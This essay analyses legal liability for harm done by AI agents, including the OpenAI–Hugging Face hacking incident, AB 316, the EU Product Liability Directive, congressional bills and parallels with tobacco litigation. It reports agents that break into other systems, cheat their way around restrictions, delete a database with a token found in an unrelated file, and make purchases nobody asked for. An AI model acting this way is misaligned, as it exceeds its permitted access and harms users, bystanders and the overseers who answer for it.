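The Philadelphia Inquirer's July 2026 headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, made the hacking sound like the models' fault. OpenAI's July statement does not use the word "rogue", but in August the company warned that AI agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

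Experts disagree about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that it had not gone rogue, because it cheated to complete a task OpenAI had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant going far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither used the description to excuse OpenAI. Woodward called its conduct "probably slightly reckless", and Hobbhahn said companies that build AI "have to be able to contain it".

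Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people at OpenAI still chose the goal, the tools and the permissions. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

The state officials also disagree with each other. California dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "The AI weaponized itself" (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Her description is more alarming but less useful in court, because it suggests that the agents, not the company, made the decision.

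The argument is strongest against claims that require intent, such as those under the federal hacking law, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. It is much weaker against negligence claims, which do not require intent. Yao's scheme moves the cost from the user to the maker when an agent drifts autonomously, but OpenAI was both, so it would pay in either case.

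US law also has an older rule that someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a bear, generally has to pay for the injuries it causes if it escapes, even if the cage was well built. Judges developed this rule for animals and might not extend it to software, but it shows that the law can hold an owner responsible for behaviour the owner neither wanted nor directed.

The word could still influence a jury. Jurors who at first blame the agents may shift some of that blame to Hugging Face, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants did with other victims, and so award it less in damages.

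## Laws that assign responsibility for AI harm

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies from defending themselves against lawsuits by arguing that their AI acted on its own. New EU rules on defective products apply from 9 December, and Colorado has a narrow rule. Congress has not passed a law on who pays when AI causes harm, but members have proposed bills that would make AI companies easier to sue and others that would protect them.

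### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law therefore applies to deployers and users as well as makers.

A defendant can still use any other defence, such as presenting evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, or blaming another person or company. If one of PocketOS's customers sued it in California over the lost bookings, PocketOS could not use the defence that the coding agent had deleted the database by itself. But it could argue that Railway had made the token too powerful, or that nobody could have expected an agent to use a token it found in an unrelated file.

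The argument that a harm was unforeseeable comes close to the forbidden defense that "the AI did it", and judges will have to separate them. Foreseeability depends on what people knew, so a plaintiff can answer that argument with earlier incidents or a company's own test results, whereas "the AI did it" would end the case whatever the company knew.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, first opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators then added the list of defences that remain available. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which co-sponsored the bill, wrote that this change ended the opposition and that the vote was unanimous. The institute compares AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot blame the dog for a bite.

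The law's direct effect is probably small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and it cited only one attempt, by Air Canada. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The Children's Advocacy Institute expects the law to save plaintiffs time, because rich companies could otherwise have spent years on motions and appeals over the argument.

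If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, the law would bar OpenAI from using the "rogue" argument as a defence. It is less clear whether the law applies to the state's own suit over the same attack, because the law covers harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not the state's.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each EU country has to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the company's servers. This largely settles for Europe whether AI counts as a product, which is still disputed in the American chatbot cases.

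Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

The Directive makes these points easier to prove:

- **Disclosure.** Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
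- **Presumption of defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company does not disclose that evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Presumption of causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Complex products.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

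The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Suppose a freelance translator in Lyon asks an agent to delete temporary files from her laptop. It deletes her family photos and her clients' documents, then buys her a €600 storage plan she did not ask for. She sues the developer and shows the court her instruction. The court orders the developer to disclose the agent's log, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Even if the developer complies, the court could presume a defect, because deleting photos when told to delete temporary files looks like an obvious malfunction. Such a malfunction typically results in lost files, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused her loss.

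The developer might reply that she clicked "yes" on the agent's approval request without reading it. Her own fault could reduce or eliminate her compensation. But the developer could not rely on a liability cap in its terms of use, because the Directive does not let companies limit their liability by contract.

However, the Directive would cover only part of what she lost:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
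| Cost of recovering the family photos | Yes |
| Distress at losing them | Only if national law allows it, or if it becomes a medically recognised psychological injury |
| Her clients' documents | No, because she used them for work |
| The €600 storage plan | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The Directive would not have helped in the agent cases from the United States either. It does not cover purely financial losses like Sebastian Heyneman's in Davos, and only individuals can claim under it, which rules out companies like PocketOS and Hugging Face. People use agents largely for work and for spending money, so the Directive leaves out much of the damage agents are likely to do. Those losses fall under ordinary contract and negligence law, which varies between countries. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but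 withdrew it in 2025.

The Directive covers psychological harm that doctors recognise, whereas the gamblers who sued DraftKings in New York lost partly because they had no physical injury.

A company can still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. EU countries can keep or remove this defence. It will be hard to use for a familiar failure, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, but may succeed for a new one.

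The Directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence could matter a great deal. Minnesota's lawyers spent nearly four years getting the cigarette makers' files. European courts generally do not offer discovery as broad as American courts do, but a company that refuses an order to disclose evidence under the Directive makes the claimant's case easier to prove.

### Colorado's rule on sharing fault

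In 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that includes a rule for dividing fault between an automated system's developer and its deployer. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the rule applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that the system materially influenced. The court divides fault according to how much each party contributed.

Suppose an employer unlawfully rejects a disabled applicant because recruitment software ranked her low, and her loss is $50,000. If the developer was 60% at fault for how it built the ranking, and the employer 40% for not checking it, their shares would be:

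$50,000 × 60% = $30,000 for the developer

$50,000 × 40% = $20,000 for the employer

Neither the employer nor the software company can therefore put all the blame on the other. But the rule covers only discrimination claims, so it does not apply to a deleted database, an unwanted purchase or a teenager's death.

According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some bills in other states would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised practices for managing risk.

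### The White House's preference for lawsuits

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration argued that the threat of lawsuits under existing law would do more for AI safety than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the surest route to safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That month AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so they are probably not enforceable as contracts, but a company that fails to carry out safety measures it publicly promised might face a deception claim.

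A good argument for this approach is that a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find out which precautions an agent needs, whereas regulators would have to predict them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that judge-made law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

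But the approach depends on courts being able to hold someone liable, and the main hacking law requires intent. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something criminal by human standards without anyone being held responsible, according to Stanciuc. This concern is stronger for crimes than for civil claims. Ohm himself proposed that Congress go further by letting people sue under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and by imposing strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from such attacks, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

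### The bills in Congress

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules | Introduced September 2025; gained sponsors in March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers and operators answer for hacking by agents | Announced around 1 October 2026 |
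| CLAIM Act | Make developers pay for some harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act | Protect developers from many suits if they disclose certain information | Announced 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Block state laws on AI development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate safety bill | Require developers to guard against catastrophic risks, and override state AI laws | Unpublished draft; talks had stalled by late September 2026 |

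The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the most complete of the liability bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarises it section by section. People could sue a developer for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would face the same claims if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If it did neither, the court would dismiss it from the case unless the developer was out of the court's reach or unable to pay. In that case, the deployer would have to pay and could then try to recover the money.

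The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. A user who lost thousands because of a defective agent could challenge a $240 cap. The same rule would cover contracts between developers and deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, complains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the underlying AI system. Its own model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

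Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Press reports disagreed in early October about whether the senators had formally introduced the bill or only announced it. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

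Both would face criminal as well as civil penalties. "Should have known" is an ordinary standard for negligence but a low one for a crime. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported hacking by their own models, neither could easily deny knowing it was possible. The dispute would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable.

Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act targets harm to third parties, such as Hugging Face. Bystanders have the strongest case for strict liability because they did not choose the product and cannot see how the developer built or tested it. But under strict liability, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay, and would probably charge customers more.

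### Could a federal standard protect AI makers?

Congress could unintentionally protect AI developers from lawsuits. It required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965, but smokers did not learn exactly which of their claims the labelling laws had barred until the Supreme Court decided Cipollone in 1992. In his opinion, Justice Stevens treated an award of damages as a kind of state "requirement". If Congress now barred state "requirements" on AI models without exempting lawsuits, developers could argue that it had also barred many negligence and design claims.

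The Great American AI Act, which Trahan drafted with Representative Jay Obernolte, would override state laws on how companies develop AI models but not those on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects that this division fails because the core safety work happens during development. If courts applied the same division to damages suits, a family might be able to sue over a company's decision to offer a chatbot to children, but not over the training that made the chatbot flatter them.

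Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act is more like the cigarette labelling laws. It would protect developers from a range of lawsuits if they met disclosure requirements, according to NBC News Clone, which adapts NBC's reports. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the AI would remain responsible for their advice. This makes some sense because a doctor can read about a system's limits and decide whether to rely on it. But disclosure would then protect the developer even from claims that it could have built a safer system, a kind of claim that the labelling laws still let smokers bring.

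Certification could also limit liability, as cigarette warning labels did. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed a presumption against liability for AI systems that a state-approved private organisation had certified. Plaintiffs could have tried to rebut the presumption, so it would have been weaker than preemption.

Congress can set a national standard and still let people sue. It did so for tobacco in 2009, when it gave the FDA authority over cigarettes and left product liability law unchanged. The AI LEAD Act would preempt only state laws that conflict with it and would let states keep stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another proposal, a March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would preempt state AI rules and create new legal claims against developers.

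In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order did not address liability for harm from AI products. Congress could still pass a law that bars suits over such harm, but the White House would find it awkward to support one after telling Congress that liability is the best guarantee of safety. I think the risk is real but avoidable, and it depends mainly on whether Congress explicitly exempts damages suits.

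### Uniform rules or state rules

The main argument for national rules is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere did not elect its legislators. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes a similar argument and wants Congress to stop one state's AI rules from reaching beyond its borders. Fifty sets of rules are also harder for a startup to follow than for Google.

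Injured people could benefit from uniformity too. The nationwide class of smokers in Castano failed partly because the judge could not work out how to apply so many states' laws. The AI LEAD Act would remove that obstacle by letting a class of individuals sue under one federal law, though the differences between users' experiences would remain.

One argument against Congress displacing state law is that, if it did so without agreeing on a substitute, injured people could have fewer rights than they have now. California and Colorado have passed laws, while bipartisan talks in the Senate stalled before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Even a federal substitute could protect people less than state law does. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft would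 create a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, but such a duty might do little for someone whose AI agent emptied a bank account. Keeping state law also lets state courts try different answers to the same question, and others can copy the ones that work.

Ball's (2025) draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules, while reinforcing judge-made liability law. This compromise seems to me the better way to get uniformity, because companies would have fewer state regulations to follow but would still have to pay for harm they caused. It would help less with harms that money cannot repair.

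Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says this could bring a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

### Early laws and late laws

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942, and no cigarette maker paid a verdict to a smoker until 2001. By contrast, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

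Supporters of early laws point to social media. The Children's Advocacy Institute argues that platforms would have been more careful with children if Section 230 had not shielded them for decades. Early laws also let companies plan, buy insurance and keep records before anyone is hurt.

Legislators may guess wrong about the harm AI causes. Bexis (2025), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and medical device companies, criticises the AI LEAD Act for basing a federal framework on "findings" about harm when no court had yet found a chatbot company liable. This criticism of the findings is fair, but it is weaker as an objection to the bill, which would still make plaintiffs prove a defect and its effect in each case.

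An early law can also favour the maker, as the first cigarette labelling act did a year after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. AB 316 forbids an argument that had not yet won a case. OpenAI can still use its main arguments against the Raines, which concern misuse and other causes.

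## How AI agents compare with cigarettes

Supporters of early AI laws often cite tobacco as the mistake to avoid. Plaintiffs in the tobacco cases were helped by the fact that makers knew about the harm, tried to hide it, and sold a product whose design kept customers dependent. How closely AI agents resemble cigarettes depends largely on whether the same conditions apply to them. Agents also raise problems that tobacco lawyers rarely or never faced.

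### Who makes the comparison

Much of the academic work comparing AI with tobacco concerns lobbying and research funding, not liability. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared how the tobacco and technology industries funded university research. They called the analogy "not perfect" and admitted that they wanted to use people's "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. Researchers at four universities later analysed 100 news articles about AI policy and identified 27 patterns of corporate influence, which TUN's *Study* likens to the tactics of tobacco, drug and oil companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls for more evidence before regulating AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics.

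Hiscott (2025) makes a similar argument in *Smokescreen* and quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." Legislators may do well to act before they have proof, but a court can't order a company to pay for an injury without proof that the company caused it.

In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances argues that tobacco companies, like AI companies now, seemed too big to control until they lost in court. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* attributes the success of the tobacco suits to proof that the industry had known the risks and suppressed the evidence, not to proof that smoking was dangerous. This is only partly right, because individual smokers still had to prove that cigarettes had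 made them ill, and many lost.

Others are more cautious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses tobacco to argue for transparency but does not suggest that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives or will follow the same path. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, warns that such comparisons can oversimplify, since smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users. Nothing suggests that AI agents kill anywhere near that share of their users. But ASH also thinks tobacco shows that waiting for an industry to regulate itself rarely works.

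### Known harm and proof of cause

Smokers are roughly 20 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer. This helps in court because a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the product "more likely than not" caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50%. Epidemiologists can estimate that probability from the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a disease among people who used a product divided by the rate among similar people who did not:

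probability that the product caused a given case = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose 1 in 1,000 nonsmokers and 20 in 1,000 smokers develop lung cancer over some period. About one of those 20 smokers would have fallen ill anyway, so smoking accounts for the other 19:

(20 − 1) ÷ 20 = 95%

If a product raises the risk by only half, the relative risk is 1.5:

(1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

Statistics alone therefore meet the standard only if the relative risk is above 2. The result is an average, so evidence about a particular person, such as a history of working with asbestos, can change it.

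No comparable figures exist for agents. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that "no system yet tracks AI harms". He cites an analysis of 151 audits in which about 8–10% of algorithms' recommendations were potentially harmful, but that percentage measures recommendations rather than injuries, and agents also do things other than make recommendations.

The best survey of agents themselves is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It records known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of them. To turn this count into a relative risk, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and how often people make similar mistakes in the same work.

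An agent's log can make up for the missing statistics by recording what caused the harm, whereas a smoker's tumour carries no record of its causes. Suppose people accidentally delete important files in 2 of every 10,000 tasks they do themselves, and lose files in 3 of every 10,000 tasks they give to an agent. The relative risk is 1.5, which would not be enough to prove that the agent caused a particular loss. But if the log shows that the agent sent the command to delete the files, the owner does not need the statistics.

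Many users would not have such a log. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. Bystanders may have even less information. Six agents identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

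A log also does not prove that the maker was careless or could have built a safer agent. It may not help much with gradual harm either. If an agent accepted slightly worse prices for thousands of shoppers, no single purchase would look wrong, and the shoppers would still need statistics to show the harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents involving their own agents, so it is easier to prove that makers know agents can do harm. But this knowledge is general, like a car maker's knowledge that brakes can fail. A plaintiff would want to show that the maker knew how often its agent failed, or knew about the particular fault that caused the loss.

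### Lying, silence and ignorance

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Their other counts, which describe the position at the end of 2025, include:

| Information about the 30 agents | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| The developer published a safety report on the agent itself, not only the model underneath | 4 |
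| The developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| The developer published scores on tests of ability | 9 |

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer complained that many developers report on the safety of the model but disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. A safe model can still become a dangerous agent if the developer gives it broad permissions and no approval step. Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, developers disclosed agent safety tests for only 4, according to MIT's *The AI Agent Index*.

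These gaps do not show that developers skipped the tests or hid bad results. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist. The website's statement that 23 agents "have no third-party testing" is less careful. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

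The law treats a maker that lied about a danger differently from one that kept quiet or never looked:

| Conduct | Cigarette makers | Agent makers | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The Tobacco Institute claimed that a study of second-hand smoke contained an error, knowing that it did not | California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate; no court has decided | Fraud or deception |
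| Silence | RJ Reynolds kept a 1955 report on lung cancer secret by calling it legal advice | Most developers publish no test results, and outsiders don't know what they found | Failure to warn, or fraud if the law required disclosure |
| Ignorance | The US companies probably agreed not to do certain animal research in-house | Some developers may have tested only the underlying model | Negligence, if a careful maker would have tested the agent |

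For most agents, the public evidence cannot distinguish silence from ignorance, but discovery could.

A company that never tested its agent may not be in a better legal position than one that tested it and hid the results. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already matter in negligence cases. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety categories for Anthropic's Claude Code but in only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. A plaintiff could use the better-documented agents to argue that testing was practical.

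### Makers that warn the public

Cigarette makers denied the dangers of smoking for decades. By contrast, when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Its risk warnings ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One risk it listed was that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

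A prospectus is weak evidence of openness, because companies must disclose risks to investors, and doing so helps protect the companies from shareholder lawsuits. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning the public long before the filing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it.

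Some critics doubt the motive behind such warnings. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said they serve regulatory capture, Fortune reported. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette makers cast doubt on current harm, whereas AI executives draw attention away from current harms, such as discrimination, by talking about future catastrophes. He offers no direct evidence that they planned this. Amodei says his concerns are genuine, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Even sincere warnings could draw attention away from current harms.

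Cigarette makers argued that smokers knew the risk from newspaper articles and the warning on the pack. An AI maker might later make a similar argument about a risk its chief executive had announced, but the argument generally works only if the user understood the specific danger. Jer Crane could not have learned from a warning about human extinction that a coding agent might find a password in an unrelated file and use it to delete his database. Also, few customers read a prospectus, whereas every smoker saw the pack.

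A clear warning inside the product would be much better evidence, for example a notice that the agent may use any password it finds, with a setting to prevent this. The IEA (2025), a British free-market think tank, argues that sellers should disclose risks that are not already obvious, and that others should then respect the customer's choice. On that principle, an AI maker that warned its customers properly would have a better claim to the freedom-of-choice defence than the cigarette makers, who used it while denying the danger.

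Public warnings make it harder to claim that the maker hid a danger, but they can also support a negligence claim, because they help to prove that the maker knew about the danger.

### Craving, reliance and careless approval

Cigarette makers designed their products to deliver enough nicotine to sustain addiction. Some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but users have much less reason to crave an agent that books flights or edits code. Such an agent may also do most of its work while the user does something else.

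Agents are more likely to make people rely on them and lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop. In an experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%.

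Neither study tested agents, which may weaken skills more because they leave the user less to do. But losing a skill differs from addiction, because a programmer who has forgotten how to do a task may need the agent without feeling any urge to use it. Most people also accept losing some skills in exchange for convenience, as they did with mental arithmetic.

Careless approval is a more immediate problem. Many agents ask permission before a risky step, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from checking every step to watching for trouble.

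Cigarette makers used the warning label to argue that smokers had accepted the risk, and the maker of an AI agent could use a user's click on "approve" in the same way. How much the click proves depends on how the prompts are designed. If a prompt appears before every trivial action, people learn to click by habit, whereas a rare prompt such as "This will delete all your backups" gives them a real choice. Staufer and colleagues report that some browser agents give users no chance to intervene once the agent has started.

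The way a maker charges for its agent also affects whether it profits from heavy use:

- **Subscription.** Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and each task costs the maker $0.50 in computing. The maker keeps $15 if the customer runs 10 tasks but loses $5 if the customer runs 50. It wants customers to keep paying, not to use the agent constantly.
- **Payment per use.** The maker earns more when customers use the agent more, as a cigarette maker does. It may also gain if the agent takes more steps than necessary, though the customer sees the bill.
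- **Advertising.** A social media company earns money from attention, but an agent that works unattended has nobody to show advertisements to. The maker might instead take payments to steer purchases. The problem then is divided loyalty, not addiction.

Addictive design is therefore the weakest part of the comparison. An agent that also acts as a companion could be an exception.

### Benefits and updates

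Agents may do far more good than cigarettes. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that agents could automate work worth $2.9 trillion a year to the US economy by 2030, though they warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Large benefits do not excuse a maker, such as a car maker, from paying for an injury, but they matter when a court weighs a design defect claim. A court would be reluctant to require an agent that could not use the internet, whereas requiring confirmation before an agent deletes a database would be only a small inconvenience to users.

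A maker can also fix an agent after selling it. A cigarette company could do nothing about the cigarettes someone had smoked in 1950, whereas the developer of an online agent can add a safeguard for every customer overnight. Being able to update an agent this way makes a safer design cheaper and strengthens the case against a maker that knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

Frequent updates also make trials harder. By the time a case reaches a jury, the maker may have replaced the agent several times, and both sides will need records of the version that caused the harm. Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider* calls foreseeability a "moving target" and gives the example of invented legal citations, now a well-known risk. A jury in 2029 should ask what the maker could have known when it released the agent, as Rose Cipollone's jurors had to imagine what people knew about smoking in 1942.

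### Several companies, or nobody in control

Rose Cipollone smoked brands from three companies, but each company made the whole cigarette. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often inside another company's product. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that neither the platform nor the business can fully see or control what the other contributed. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is to blame.

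In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that an agent's autonomy could protect everyone involved from liability. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can argue that the request was harmless, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

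Hilbert answers that people made deliberate choices at every stage: the developer chose the training goal and data, the deployer chose the setting and safeguards, and the user wrote the request. He would divide liability by how specific each party's intention was and how far it could foresee the harm. This helps identify the people whose decisions mattered, but choosing a training goal is different from intending everything that follows. Hilbert also acknowledges that the shares are still hard to determine when many companies build one system.

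Someone harmed by a downloadable AI model may have nobody to sue. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, remove its safeguards and keep no log. The developer cannot update that copy or shut it down, and could reasonably argue that it should not be held responsible for what a stranger did with a modified version. The injured person could reply that a developer who cannot recall a product should test it more carefully before release. That argument is stronger if the fault was in the original model than if the stranger introduced it. If the stranger is anonymous or has no money, the victim may get no compensation from either the stranger or the developer.

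### A user who gives instructions

A smoker can decide whether to light a cigarette, but an AI agent's user can also set its goal, its budget and sometimes how much risk it should take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which OpenAI funded, describes two ways to design an agent. It can be a proxy that copies the user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude to risk the developer sets or limits.

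Their example is a choice between a popular restaurant, where the chance of getting a table is 50%, and a mediocre one that takes reservations. Suppose the user rates dinner at the popular restaurant 10, dinner at the other 4 and no dinner 0. On average, the popular restaurant is the better choice:

50% × 10 = 5, compared with 100% × 4 = 4

An agent that maximises the average outcome would pick the popular restaurant despite the risk of getting no table, but a cautious user might prefer a restaurant where a table is certain. She could hardly blame the agent's maker for a missed dinner if she had told the agent to take the gamble, but she would have a better complaint if the maker had built it in without telling her.

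The same reasoning applies to larger losses. The freedom-of-choice defence is most convincing when the user knowingly chose a risky setting and lost her own money. It is much weaker if the maker chose the setting. It is also much weaker if the agent deleted a client's records, because the client had no say in how much risk the agent took.
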